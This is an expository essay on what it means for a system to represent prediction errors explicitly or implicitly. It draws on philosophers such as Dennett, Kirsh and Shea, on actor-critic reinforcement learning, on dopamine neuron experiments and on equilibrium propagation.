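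A pocket calculator also scores low on variety. It can work out that y = 2x + 1 gives 11 when x is 5, but it cannot pretend that the answer is 12 or report its confidence in 11. An error signal might be similarly limited to adjusting a single connection, while another, just as quick to read, might also direct attention and leave a trace in memory. Kirsh's measure gives the two signals the same score if the reader is the mechanism that adjusts the connection, but the second is more explicit on Clark's scheme. Dennett similarly thought explicit representation useful because many routines can read the same item.

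Because a network can store many things in one set of weights, Clark and another philosopher, Hugh Clapin, concluded that location, movability and fixed meaning could not be requirements for mental representations, and that only availability mattered. Knowledge stored in weights would then be explicit as long as the system could readily use it. Kirsh, as Steiner reads him, still required a distinct physical state, but also required accessibility, which he considered more important.

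### Were the ordinary notions confused?

The cognitive scientist Robert Hadley replied in 1995 that Kirsh had not shown our ordinary use of "explicit" and "implicit" to be seriously confused or inconsistent. A defender of Hadley could say that the donkey in the word-search puzzle is explicit but hard to find, and that since we already have words for both properties, there is no contradiction to clear up.

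Hadley also thought the constant-time criterion far too strict, because it would exclude virtually all natural-language sentences. Longer sentences normally take longer to understand, so reading a sentence is not a constant-time operation. Yet if "The reward was larger than predicted" does not explicitly represent that the reward was larger than predicted, it is hard to think of anything that does.

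Kirsh's later version can accommodate some of this. His example was "Police police police police police", a grammatical English sentence which says that police whom other police police police police. Most readers cannot extract this meaning without help, so there is some reason to deny that every sentence is explicit merely because it is a sentence. If explicitness comes in degrees, a short plain sentence can be highly explicit and the police sentence much less so. But Kirsh then no longer has a line between explicit and implicit, and Hadley wanted to keep one. In the late 1980s researchers had argued over whether the mind represents its beliefs and rules explicitly, as traditional AI programs did, or implicitly, as neural networks seemed to. Hadley's definitions kept this dispute meaningful. On Kirsh's measure, the two sides would have to say how explicit they meant, and for which part of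 the mind.

Martínez and Ezquerro (1998), in *Explicitness With Psychological Ground*, took a position between the structural and process views. Their three conditions for explicit information keep a structural requirement, but they also treated explicitness as a continuous dimension. They complained that earlier accounts had little connection with psychological research, and drew on the work of Annette Karmiloff-Smith, among others. She argued that knowledge becomes explicit in several steps before it becomes conscious. If she was right, a division into explicit and implicit would miss the steps in between, as would any test that relied on what people can report.

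### Accessible and accessed

Steiner objects that how easily a system can access information depends on the system's abilities, whereas he thinks explicitness should depend on the physical state that carries the information. He would use accessibility to decide what a system explicitly knows, but not what it explicitly represents. Kirsh's defenders could reply that Dennett's earlier definition already required a mechanism for reading the item, and that Kirsh also considered how much processing the mechanism needs.

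Steiner also objects that some information is available only to specialised parts of the mind. Most of the information processed in early vision is of this kind. If explicit information had to be widely available, this information would not be explicit, although it is physically present and affects what a person does. The objection counts against Clark and Clapin, who wanted explicit information to be available for various uses. It is weaker against Kirsh's criterion, as long as a part of the system can count as the reader, because information that only the visual system can read quickly is then explicit for the visual system.

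The most serious objection to Kirsh's criterion is that information can be accessible at a moment when the system is not accessing it. For example, an idle network that has stored a prediction as a weight of 0.46 will need only one step to produce the prediction when the next input arrives. If ease of access is all that matters, the prediction is already explicit while the network is idle, just as it is when a unit is active at 0.46. Steiner thinks that a theory of explicitness must distinguish the stored state from the active one. Kirsh could use his 1990 conditions to exclude weights that store many things at once, because the system cannot easily separate the items in them, but they would not exclude a weight that stores a single prediction.

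A state can also be active without anything reading it. Suppose an engineer disconnects the mechanism that adjusts the learned value but leaves the error unit running. The unit still reaches 0.6 when the reward arrives, but the signal has no effect, although the mechanism could read it immediately if reconnected. Something similar may happen in a brain if a chemical blocks the cells that normally receive a signal. Anyone who thinks an error makes a moment pleasant or unpleasant therefore has to specify whether this requires a stored error, an active one or one that something is reading at that moment.

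### Definitions that rely on function

Steiner's own definition requires an active state. He proposes that a content is explicitly represented in a system at a certain time if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. The structure can be a pattern of activity scattered over several regions, and its neurons can take part in other patterns, but the pattern as a whole must carry only one content. Steiner even allows every neuron in a pattern to belong to other patterns, provided that something such as the timing of the activity or the onward connections distinguishes the pattern from each of the others. If exactly the same activity carried two contents, neither would be explicit.

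Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, also define explicitness by function, but they start from ordinary conversation. Someone who says that the present king of France is bald conveys that France has a king without saying so, and someone who calls a man a bachelor conveys that he is unmarried. What the words mean is explicit, and what must also be true for them to have this meaning is implicit. Similarly, a fact is explicit in a mind if some internal state has the function of indicating that fact, and the supporting facts are implicit. The system must also have at least one other state to go into when the fact does not hold or when it is unsure, so a unit stuck at 0.6 would indicate nothing.

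In *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction*, Dienes and Perner apply this test to the dance a honeybee uses to tell others where to find nectar. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, so the direction is explicit. Nothing in the dance varies with whether it is about nectar or something else, so it represents only implicitly that nectar lies in that direction. An error signal could work similarly, with the activity of a single unit varying with the size of the error and so making the size explicit. But if the unit responds in the same way to every kind of surprise, it does not explicitly represent which prediction failed. That depends on the circumstances, such as the arrival of a particular reward. According to Perner and Dienes, what is explicit has its effects through differences inside the system, while what is implicit has them through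 the setting.

Dienes and Perner find the same gap in human perception. People shown the word "butter" too briefly to notice it become more likely to mention butter when asked to name milk products. They do not give the word when asked what was flashed, though they do better if told to guess. Dienes and Perner suggest that these people represent the meaning "butter" explicitly, but not the fact that a word with this meaning has just appeared. An error might similarly change what a system does next even if the system has no state that indicates what the error was about.

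On this account, a system that holds only the prediction 0.4 and the outcome 1 does not represent its error even implicitly, because the prediction's meaning does not depend on the difference between them. Perner and Dienes make a similar point about a mathematician who knows Peano's axioms but does not thereby implicitly know all the arithmetic that follows from them. Two of their critics had used "latent" for knowledge that is merely spread over stored examples, and Perner and Dienes agreed that such knowledge is not implicit just because it is there. The error in the two numbers would be latent in roughly this sense. It is implicit in Dennett's terms if arithmetic counts as logic, and nearly explicit in Kirsh's terms for a reader that can subtract.

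Steiner disagrees with Dienes and Perner about weights. In networks that use Hebbian learning, a connection becomes stronger when the units at both ends are active together. Perner and Dienes argue that such a weight has the function of indicating that two things occur together, such as a sound and food. The weight can also misrepresent, since it will be wrong if one of the units sometimes responds to the wrong thing. This seems enough to make the association explicit on their definition, but it is not enough on Steiner's, because a stored weight is not an active state and one weight usually helps to store many things. Only the first reason would apply to a network that had learned a single association.

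Neither definition measures how much computation it takes to extract one part of a state that represents several things in combination. Perner and Dienes describe an experiment in which people learned to recognise members of a category such as "red triangle" and were then shown shapes without colour. People who had learned with their full attention could still pick out triangles as possible members, but those who had learned while distracted were rather poor at it. The distracted learners seem to have represented the combination without representing its parts. A learning system might likewise have a state for "large reward, better than predicted" and no separate state for "better than predicted". The error would not be explicit in this system by the test of matching distinctions, but by Kirsh's measure its explicitness would depend on how much computation it took to separate the error from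 the size of the reward.

Hampton, in a commentary on Dienes and Perner's article, questioned whether implicit knowledge uses the same concepts as explicit knowledge, and suggested that it may be a different form of representation. If so, a system would have to translate implicit knowledge before its other parts could use it. By Kirsh's criterion, the more computation this translation takes, the less explicit the information was.

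## A dedicated temporal-difference error signal

Some learning programs store the prediction error in its own place in memory, where other parts of the program read it. One of the clearest examples is the actor-critic algorithm, a common form of reinforcement learning with two parts that learn at once. The critic estimates the value of each state. The actor keeps a numerical preference for each action and chooses actions with higher preferences more often. Both parts learn from the same temporal-difference (TD) error, δ.

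### One error, read twice

Suppose an agent can go left or right from a state that the critic values at 0.4. The actor's preferences for the two actions are both 0, so it chooses each of them half the time. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both parts, one cycle goes like this:

1. The actor chooses to go right.
2. The agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends.
3. The program computes δ = 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and stores it in a variable.
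4. The critic reads the variable and raises the value of the state from 0.4 to 0.46.
5. The actor reads the same variable, raises its preference for going right by 0.03 and lowers its preference for going left by 0.03. (The usual rule scales the change by how unlikely the choice was, here one half.) The chance of going right next time is now about 51.5%.
6. At the next step, the program computes a new δ and writes it over the old one.

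The actor and critic both learn from an error of 0.6 only because the program computed it once and stored it until both had used it. If the actor recomputed the error after step 4, it would use the critic's new value of 0.46 and get 0.54.

The variable δ meets Dennett's three conditions for explicit representation. It is an item in the computer's memory, its possible values have meanings, and two routines read it. They also respond to it as a difference, because a negative number makes them lower the value and the preference. It meets Kirsh's conditions too, because each routine can find and use the number in a single short step. But the error is explicit only for these two learning routines, because the routine that chooses actions reads the preferences and never reads δ.

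An error of 0.6 doesn't identify which state or action went better than predicted, so other parts of the algorithm have to. Gershman (2017) describes a version in which the value is a weighted sum of features, such as whether a light is on, and each weight changes in proportion to δ multiplied by its feature. If the light is on (1) and a tone is off (0), an error of 0.6 changes only the light's weight. Other versions keep an eligibility trace, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a short-term memory that assigns responsibility for a reward to earlier states. They give the example of a cook who tastes the dish only at the end and has to work out which step of the recipe went wrong. With a trace, one error can correct several steps at once.

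### When the learner is a separate process

In a small program, the actor, the critic and δ may all be in the same few lines of code. In large deep reinforcement-learning systems, engineers often separate acting from learning. IMPALA, which DeepMind researchers published in 2018, runs many copies of the acting network at once. The copies send their experience to a central learner, which computes the errors, updates the weights and sends back the new weights but not the errors.

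The delay between acting and learning also changes which prediction the error measures. Many systems use experience replay, in which the learner stores past transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) and learns from them later. The agent may have predicted 0.4 when it acted and received 1. If the value has risen to 0.9 by the time the learner draws that transition, δ is 0.1, which is the error in the current value, whereas the agent's original prediction was off by 0.6.

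Some systems use δ for more than learning. In prioritised replay, the learner stores the size of the last error with each transition and draws transitions with large errors more often. In its simplest form, a transition with an error of 0.6 is drawn three times as often as one with an error of −0.2. The error is kept after the update and used by another process, which makes it more explicit on Clark's scheme, although that process uses only its size. In Ape-X, another system from 2018, the acting machines compute the first error for each transition to set its initial priority for replay. Even there, the network that chooses the actions does not take the error as an input.

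So whether "the agent" explicitly represents its error depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole training system, it does. If the agent is the acting network, then it does not, any more than a robot reads a shopping list that is taped to its back. After training, engineers often discard the learner, and then no δ exists anywhere. (A network might learn to compute errors of its own in its activations, which researchers have looked for in language models.)

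An animal has no separate training process to discard. If its brain computes a TD error, the cells that receive the error may also store learned values and help choose actions.

### The dopamine recordings of 1997

Dopamine neurons are cells in the midbrain that release dopamine, much of it into the striatum, a large structure under the cortex that helps to select actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compares recordings from these cells with TD errors. Monkeys learned that a light or a sound came about a second before a squirt of fruit juice. The table shows the errors that TD learning predicts after this learning, with a juice reward of 1 and no discounting.

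| What happens | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without a cue | +1 at the juice | Burst at the juice |
| Cue, then juice | +1 at the cue, 0 at the juice | Burst at the cue, no change at the juice |
| Cue, then no juice | +1 at the cue, −1 when the juice was due | Burst at the cue, then a dip when the juice was due |

Nothing predicts the cue, so it produces a positive error. The juice that follows produces none, because it is no better than the animal now predicts. If the neurons simply responded to reward, or to the pleasure of drinking, they should have fired when the expected juice arrived. Starkweather and Uchida point out that the Rescorla–Wagner model can explain the smaller response to an expected reward, but not necessarily the response to the cue or the timing of the dip. TD models of these data represent time within each trial by treating each moment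 after the cue as a separate feature. Gershman notes that later work questioned whether this is an adequate account of how animals keep time.

Other recordings fit the same pattern, though not in every cell. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a review, reports a multistep task in which the responses of monkey neurons matched the difference between the sum of several future rewards and the prediction of that sum. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, researchers changed rats' rewards without warning and compared each neuron's firing in the first and last five trials after a change. Of 44 dopamine neurons, 13 changed their firing significantly when the reward was better than expected, and 7 did when an expected reward failed to arrive. As a group, the neurons shifted in the predicted directions, so the signal was clearer in the population than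 in most single cells.

The signal also covers a much wider range of positive errors than negative ones, because dopamine neurons have a low baseline firing rate. A neuron that fires four times a second can easily speed up to twenty, but it cannot slow down by sixteen. If a cue predicts juice only half the time, the errors never disappear, and the positive and negative ones do not cancel when averaged over many trials. In *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) show that this average climbs gradually as the reward approaches. Other researchers had seen the climb in monkeys and had taken it to represent the animal's uncertainty. The same recording could therefore be interpreted as prediction error or as uncertainty, and the choice depended on a model of how the averaging worked.

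### Where the subtraction happens

A dopamine neuron that fires less for an expected reward could be subtracting the expectation from its response or doing something else, such as dividing by it. Suppose an unexpected small reward produces a response of 4 and a large one produces 10. Subtracting 3 would leave responses of 1 and 7, while halving would leave 2 and 5. Eshel and colleagues (2015) tested this by giving mice rewards of many sizes, sometimes after an odour that predicted reward. The odour reduced the response to each size by about the same amount, as subtraction would. They also found that neighbouring inhibitory neurons contribute to the reduction, since activating or silencing them with light changed the dopamine neurons' responses. These results are the best evidence that the signal varies with the difference between reward and prediction, as an explicit prediction error must.

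Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the step that compares one moment with the next. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. Instead of a reward, five mice received light pulses that released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. The pulses followed one odour on 75% of its trials and never followed another. Over training, the first odour began to trigger dopamine release, the response to the expected pulses shrank, and a dip appeared when the pulses did not come. Three control mice, whose dopamine neurons did not respond to the light, showed no such changes. The learned response and the dip were small, about 5% of the response to an unexpected drop of water. D1 neurons, a class of striatal cells, came to respond more strongly to the odour, as an estimate of value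 should.

Campbell and colleagues then used light to drive the D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. The D1 neurons' activity followed the light, whether it was steady, rising or falling. The dopamine neurons responded to changes, firing more when the stimulation began and less when it stopped. During long, steady stimulation their activity settled below its starting level, and stronger stimulation made it settle lower.

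This last result distinguishes a TD error from a simple rate of change, which would be zero when the value is constant. If the value stays at 0.4 and there is no reward, the TD error is γ × 0.4 − 0.4, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1. Future reward should become more valuable as it gets closer, so a constant value means that the expected reward is no closer. Campbell and colleagues estimated a γ of 0.53 per second from the responses of single dopamine neurons. With that γ, a value that stays at 0.4 for one second gives an error of about −0.19.

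Campbell and colleagues found the same kind of comparison in the circuits of three parts of the striatum. When they silenced the nucleus accumbens with a drug during ordinary conditioning with water, the dopamine response to predicted water rose sharply but the response to unpredicted water did not, as expected if the region supplies the prediction. The work is a preprint and used artificial stimulation. Campbell and colleagues say that natural behaviour involves further circuits that may change the result.

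Their experiment with untrained mice also makes it hard to assign the circuit a fixed meaning. The dopamine neurons responded as though the value had risen, although the mice had no reason to expect more reward than before. If the neurons represent reward prediction errors, their response to the light was a misrepresentation. But one could also say that the circuit compares its present input with its recent input, whatever that input is, and that the result is a reward prediction error only when the input is a prediction of reward.

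### Does anything read the signal?

A signal that varies with the error is explicit only if something in the brain uses it. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) tested this in rats with a procedure called blocking. A rat first learns that one cue predicts a sweet drink. The experimenter then presents a new cue along with the old one before the same drink. Rats normally learn little about the new cue, because the old one already predicts the drink, leaving no error to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons as the drink arrived, the rats did learn about the new cue. In a further test, activating the neurons when an expected drink failed to arrive slowed the rats' loss of the learned response. So some mechanism responds to dopamine by changing what the animal has learned.

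But the result doesn't settle how the mechanism uses the signal. The rats may have learned that the new cue is valuable, or only that the drink follows it. A TD error would produce only the first kind of learning, since δ changes nothing but values. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) point out that such a mechanism creates no explicit link between a cue and the particular reward it predicts. They argue that many dopamine responses that look like errors in value could be errors about specific features of the reward. Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020), in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, activated dopamine neurons in rats while the animals were learning which events followed which. The rats learned the connections, but the earlier cues did not become valuable in themselves.

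Researchers have also found that the predictions in the subtraction contain more than the simplest TD models allow. In those models, a cue's value is cached, meaning it is built up from direct experience of what followed the cue. Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors in a common framework*, tested rats with cues that had never come before a reward. For example, a rat first hears a tone followed by a click, and later learns that the click predicts food. It has never received food after the tone, so the tone's cached value would be zero. The dopamine neurons still responded to such cues, as they did to cues with a history of reward.

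Defenders of the error theory have answered in two ways. Gershman keeps a single error about value and puts the extra knowledge into the animal's beliefs about how cues and outcomes are related. A rat that believes the tone leads to the click, and the click to food, will already assign the tone some value, and the error is computed from that value by the usual subtraction. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman instead widen the error to cover predictions about sensory events as well as reward, so the signal is still always an error but is no longer always about reward.

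Under the wider theory, the error signal would have to be spread over many neurons, because one number cannot convey both that a drink was sweeter than expected and that it tasted of vanilla instead of chocolate. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) reports that groups of dopamine neurons do carry information about which sensory prediction failed. For this information to be explicit, something would also have to respond to the pattern across the group. Receiving cells that only add up the dopamine reaching them cannot detect that pattern.

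### Many errors, or several kinds

Even when every neuron signals an error about reward, the errors may differ. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise. A learner that responds equally to good and bad surprises will settle on a prediction of 0.5, the average. A learner that adjusts its prediction three times as much after a good surprise as after a bad one of the same size will settle at 0.75, and one with the opposite bias will settle at 0.25. If a reward of 0.5 now arrives, the learner predicting 0.75 has an error of −0.25 and the one predicting 0.25 has an error of +0.25.

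Dabney and colleagues (2020) found this kind of spread when they reanalysed the mouse recordings from Eshel's group. Individual dopamine neurons switched between bursts and dips at different reward sizes, so the same middling reward made some cells burst and others dip. From the spread, the researchers could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had received, as the theory of distributional reinforcement learning predicts. The animal then has no single error to represent, but each neuron can still explicitly represent the error in its own prediction, as long as its signal reaches the mechanism that corrects that prediction.

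Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found dopamine release that seems unrelated to reward. Mice heard a short cloud of tones and had to go to one side if the tones were mostly low and to the other if mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail (rear) of the striatum, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and it hardly responded to the reward.

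Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the tail receives an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the animal had predicted it. If a mouse has turned left after a sound half the time, the error when it turns left again is 0.5. Once it turns left 90% of the time, the error is 0.1. Consistent with this, the recordings showed that dopamine in the tail decreased as the mice learned, even after allowing for changes in how they moved. It was smaller when a mouse repeated the same response to the same sound, and it rose again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound. It did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than predicted.

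Directly activating dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum as mice made a choice gradually biased them towards that choice over the session. The activation did not affect the choice in progress, and mice showed no sign of finding it pleasant or unpleasant when it depended on their location. Activating the fibres in the ventral striatum at the moment of choice did not produce this bias.

Greenstreet and colleagues also built a model that adds a third part to an actor-critic. The reward prediction error updates the actor and the critic, as in the worked example, while the action prediction error updates the third part, which only learns to repeat what the animal has done. This part cannot learn the task alone, because a mouse that chooses at random would learn to keep choosing at random. Once the actor starts to favour the correct side, the third part reinforces the habit and speeds up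 learning. If the actor's own learning then fades, the habit controls the choices. Consistent with this, silencing cells in the tail had little effect on the mice's choices early in training and a growing effect after they reached about 65% correct.

If they are right, the same amount of dopamine could signal an error about reward in one part of the striatum and an error about action in another. The receiving cells would not need to distinguish the two as long as each region gets only one kind. The tail may get more than one, however. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to air puffs and loud sounds and seems to support learning about threats. Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same mice, and suggest that two groups of dopamine neurons may send separate signals to the region.

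The dopamine signal can also be divided in time. Some dopamine neurons respond to stimuli that have no reward value, or even to unpleasant ones. *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling* (Schultz, 2016) defends the error theory by splitting the response into two components. A brief early burst signals that something has happened, before the animal has identified it, and the reward prediction error follows. On this account, the error theory applies only to the later part of each response, so a mechanism that treated the early burst as a reward prediction error would sometimes be wrong.

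### Is dopamine an error at all?

Other researchers think the whole framework is mistaken. Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by working backwards from a reward to the events that reliably came before it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding. Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the idea, has discussed it in The Transmitter's *Reward prediction error* coverage as a way to "look back" for causes. In one test, the team gave mice sweet drops at random times, with no cue. On a simple TD account, the dopamine response to an unpredictable drop should stay the same, or shrink a little as the animal comes to expect drops in that place. Instead, it grew as the mice gained experience. If this proposal is right, dopamine represents something about the past rather than an error in a prediction.

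Qian and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Gershman and the neuroscientist Naoshige Uchida, replied with an experiment that tested the two theories against each other. Mice learned that an odour predicted water, then received extra water between trials. Their anticipatory licking and their dopamine response to the odour both declined when the extra water came without warning, but not when a different odour announced it. The theory of Jeong and colleagues did not predict this difference. A TD model did, provided that it represented the time between trials properly. The defence works, but it also shows how much TD models depend on assumptions about what state the animal thinks it is in. A critic might reasonably complain that with enough freedom to choose the states, a TD model could fit almost any result.

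*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) proposes another alternative, in which dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from what it has just done. In the worked example, the critic's value rises by 0.06, which is a learning rate of 0.1 multiplied by an error of 0.6. Doubling either number doubles the change, so an experiment that boosts dopamine and finds faster learning cannot show whether dopamine was the rate or the error. Dips in dopamine are more informative, because a negative error can lower a value, whereas a learning rate can shrink to zero but cannot reverse the direction of learning. Dips are also harder to measure, since dopamine neurons have so little room to slow their firing.

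Dopamine also rises gradually in some tasks as an animal approaches a goal. This is puzzling if dopamine signals error, because an animal that knows the way should have nothing left to learn. *Dopamine Ramps Are a Consequence of Reward Prediction Errors* (2014) describes conditions under which TD learning would produce such a ramp. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, proposed that values the animal infers by planning go into the revised estimate, but not into the prediction that the estimate corrects. Suppose the learned value of the present place is 0.4, and planning gives the next place a value of 0.7. Ignoring discounting and reward, the error is 0.3, even though the animal foresaw that it would get there. On this theory the signal is still an error, but the error is in the learned values, judged against values from planning.

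### Shea's argument that error signals are about representations

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012) that if at least some dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors, those signals are metarepresentations, meaning that they represent something about other representations. He notes that people usually think of metarepresentation as a sophisticated achievement, and that researchers dispute whether it exists outside humans, dolphins and some other primates. Error signals occur in primates, rodents and perhaps even insects. If Shea is right, some metarepresentation is very common and requires no concepts.

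Shea's test for metarepresentation is that the content of some other representation must figure in the conditions under which a signal is correct. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post that shares its title with Shea's paper, gives the example of a price tag. One person remarks that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer, and another that the price is lower than last week. Both remarks are about a representation, but only the second is a metarepresentation, because it is about the tag's content.

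He then applies the test to a simple learner that chooses an action, receives an immediate reward and compares it with the reward it had associated with that action. A signal of 0.6 is correct only if the reward exceeds the stored expectation by 0.6. The signal's correctness condition therefore includes what the stored expectation represents, so the signal passes the test. Shea thinks it also has an imperative content, which is to revise the expectation upwards in proportion.

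One could resist Shea's reading by saying that the signal is about the world, and means only that more reward has arrived than this action usually brings. The two readings differ when the learner's stored expectation is wrong. Suppose an action has always brought a reward of 1, but the learner has tried it only a few times and has reached a value of 0.4. The next reward is again 1, and the signal is 0.6. This reward is no more than usual, but it is more than the learner expected, which explains why raising the value is the right response. Evidence from animals also favours Shea. Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal belief in choice accuracy during a perceptual decision*, found that the dopamine signal depended on an animal's own confidence that it had judged a difficult stimulus correctly.

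The imperative content of the error signal δ is easier to explain without metarepresentation. "Raise the expected reward" mentions what a state represents, while "strengthen this connection" mentions only the physical state, and the learner does the same thing under either instruction. The difference matters in an actor-critic algorithm, because δ also goes to the actor, whose preferences are not predictions of reward and so cannot be too low in the way a prediction can. A positive δ can plausibly mean to the critic that its estimate was too low, but to the actor it seems to mean something closer to "do more of that". The same variable may therefore be a metarepresentation for the critic but not for the actor.

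The circuit that Campbell and colleagues described suggests another objection. Cells in the eye that respond to movement also compare their present input with their input a moment earlier, but they represent movement, not the light-sensitive cells that feed them. By the same reasoning, dopamine neurons, which compare present and recent input from the striatum, may not represent anything about the striatum. The best reply is that the signals have different uses. An animal uses a movement signal to deal with whatever is moving. The dopamine signal goes back to the striatum and changes how strongly the D1 neurons respond to the same odour next time, so it acts on the estimates that produced it.

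Figdor accepts that error signals are about something but denies that they represent it. In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor argues that they are evaluations, with their own purpose and standards of success. The argument begins with the philosopher Brian Skyrms's view that a signal's content is how much it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. If smoke raises the probability of fire from 0.5 to 0.9, its content for fire is the logarithm of 0.9/0.5, or log 1.8. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that an animal needs to know how likely fire is now, and gains nothing from also knowing how much the probability has changed.

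Figdor thinks the objection overlooks signals whose function is to indicate a change. An error of 0.6 does not specify how much reward to expect, but it is exactly what a mechanism needs to adjust an estimate it already holds. This fairly describes what δ does in the critic, but it is less clear that it rules out representation, since the signal can still be wrong, as any representation must be able to be. Shea could accept that error signals are evaluations and add that they evaluate a representation.

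Much then depends on what determines a signal's content. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, argue that theories which explain representation in terms of information alone cannot account for metarepresentation. For example, the critic stores its value estimate in the strength of its connections, so the two change together, and a signal that carries information about one carries information about the other. Information alone therefore cannot determine whether the signal means that the estimate is too low or that the connections are too weak. Shea's conclusion needs a theory that also considers what the signal is for. On such a theory, the action prediction errors in the tail of the striatum would also be metarepresentations if the tail represents how likely the mouse is to turn left, but not if it holds only a tendency to turn left.

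## Errors implied by activity but not signalled separately

A learner may have no separate signal for error, such as a dopamine neuron or the variable δ. Suppose one unit has an activation of 0.4, the reward the learner predicted, and another has an activation of 1, the reward it received. The error is the difference, 0.6, but no unit has that activation. Several theories of learning in the cortex describe networks roughly like this, in which units represent the quantities that determine an error but no unit represents the error itself.

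### Two numbers without their difference

The error in this learner is implicit on Dennett's definition, if arithmetic counts as logic. On Kirsh's criterion it is nearly explicit, provided that some part of the learner receives both activations and can subtract. Four imaginary learners show how far apart the two criteria are:

| What the learner has | Dennett's definition | Kirsh's criterion |
|---|---|---|
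| 0.4 and 1, but no part receives both | Implicit | Out of reach |
| 0.4 and 1, and one part subtracts them | Implicit | Nearly explicit for that part |
| 0.6 in a code that takes 1,000 steps to decode | Explicit | Far from explicit |
| 0.6 in a unit that other parts read directly | Explicit | Explicit |

Dennett's and Kirsh's criteria rank the learners in the second and third rows in opposite orders, so Kirsh did not merely add degrees to Dennett's categories.

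Each criterion also leaves out a difference between learners. Dennett's definition puts the first two in the same class, although only the second can learn from its mistake. Kirsh's criterion puts the second close to the fourth, although in the fourth any number of parts can use the same 0.6. In the second, every part that needs the error has to receive both numbers and subtract them itself, so the parts may disagree. The actor and critic would disagree, for example, if the critic changed its value before the actor worked out the error.

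A defender of Dennett could reply that the second learner's error becomes explicit as soon as the learner subtracts, because the result has to be stored somewhere. This is true of an ordinary computer, which writes the result to a register in its processor. But suppose two people pull a rope in opposite directions, one with a force of 1 and the other with a force of 0.4. The rope moves as if someone were pulling it with a force of 0.6, though nobody is. Similarly, the two activations might push the strength of a connection in opposite directions, so that it changes in proportion to their difference. It is hard to say whether the net push is a physical item of the kind Dennett had in mind. For Kirsh this hardly matters, since the connection responds to the difference without further computation.

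The two criteria differ on whether an error must exist separately before a system can use it. To apply either one to a real learner, we need to know how the learner makes the comparison.

### Learning from two settled states

An error can be implied by the difference between a network's activity at two times. In *Equilibrium Propagation*, Scellier and Bengio (2016) introduced a method that uses this difference in networks whose connections work in both directions with equal strength. Each pattern of activity in such a network has an energy, a number that depends on the activations and weights. The activity changes in the direction that lowers the energy until it reaches an equilibrium, as a ball rolls downhill and settles in a dip.

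The smallest example has two units. The trainer holds the input unit at 1, and a connection with a weight of 0.4 joins it to an output unit with activation s. Leaving out a constant, the energy is ½s² − 0.4s. The correct output is 1, and the cost of a wrong output is half the square of the miss, ½(1 − s)². Training then goes like this:

1. In the free phase, the target has no influence. The output settles at 0.4, where the energy is lowest. This is the network's prediction.
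2. In the nudged phase, the trainer adds the cost to the energy, multiplied by a small number β (beta), here 0.2. This pulls the output towards the target with a force of β(1 − s), which is 0.12 at first. The output settles at 0.5, where the pull of the target balances the pull of the rest of the network.
3. For each connection, the rule multiplies the activations of its two units at each equilibrium, subtracts the free product from the nudged product, and divides by β. This gives (1 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4) / 0.2 = 0.5.
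4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.45.

In symbols, the rule for the connection between units i and j is:

ΔW ∝ (1/β)(uᵢ^β uⱼ^β − uᵢ⁰ uⱼ⁰)

Here u⁰ is a unit's activation at the free equilibrium and u^β its activation at the nudged one. (In the full version, each activation first passes through a function that converts it to a firing rate.)

The estimate of 0.5 is somewhat below the exact error of 0.6. With β at 0.02, the estimate is 0.588, and Scellier and Bengio prove that it approaches the true gradient as β approaches zero. *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021) shows that the mismatch is of the order of β with one nudged phase, but only of the order of β² if a second nudged phase pushes the output away from the target. In the example, a β of −0.2 lowers the output to 0.25. The two nudged outputs differ by 0.25, and dividing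 by 0.4, the difference between the two β values, gives 0.625, which is closer to 0.6. The rule now compares an output slightly better than the prediction with one slightly worse, and no longer uses the prediction itself.

The method is more useful in a network with hidden units, which lie between input and output and have no targets. Suppose an input of 1 feeds a hidden unit through a weight of 0.6, and a weight of 0.5 joins the hidden unit to the output. In the free phase, the hidden unit settles at 0.80 and the output at 0.40. When the target pulls the output up to about 0.53, the hidden unit also rises, to about 0.86, because the connection between them works both ways. The rule then raises the first weight in proportion to (0.86 − 0.80) / 0.2, which is about 0.32 before rounding. The exact gradient would give 0.40. The hidden unit's share of the error reaches it through the same connections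 and process that produced the prediction.

Scellier and Bengio trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits. Unlike backpropagation, their method does not need a second kind of computation for a backward pass. The networks misclassified none of the training examples and between 2% and 3% of new ones.

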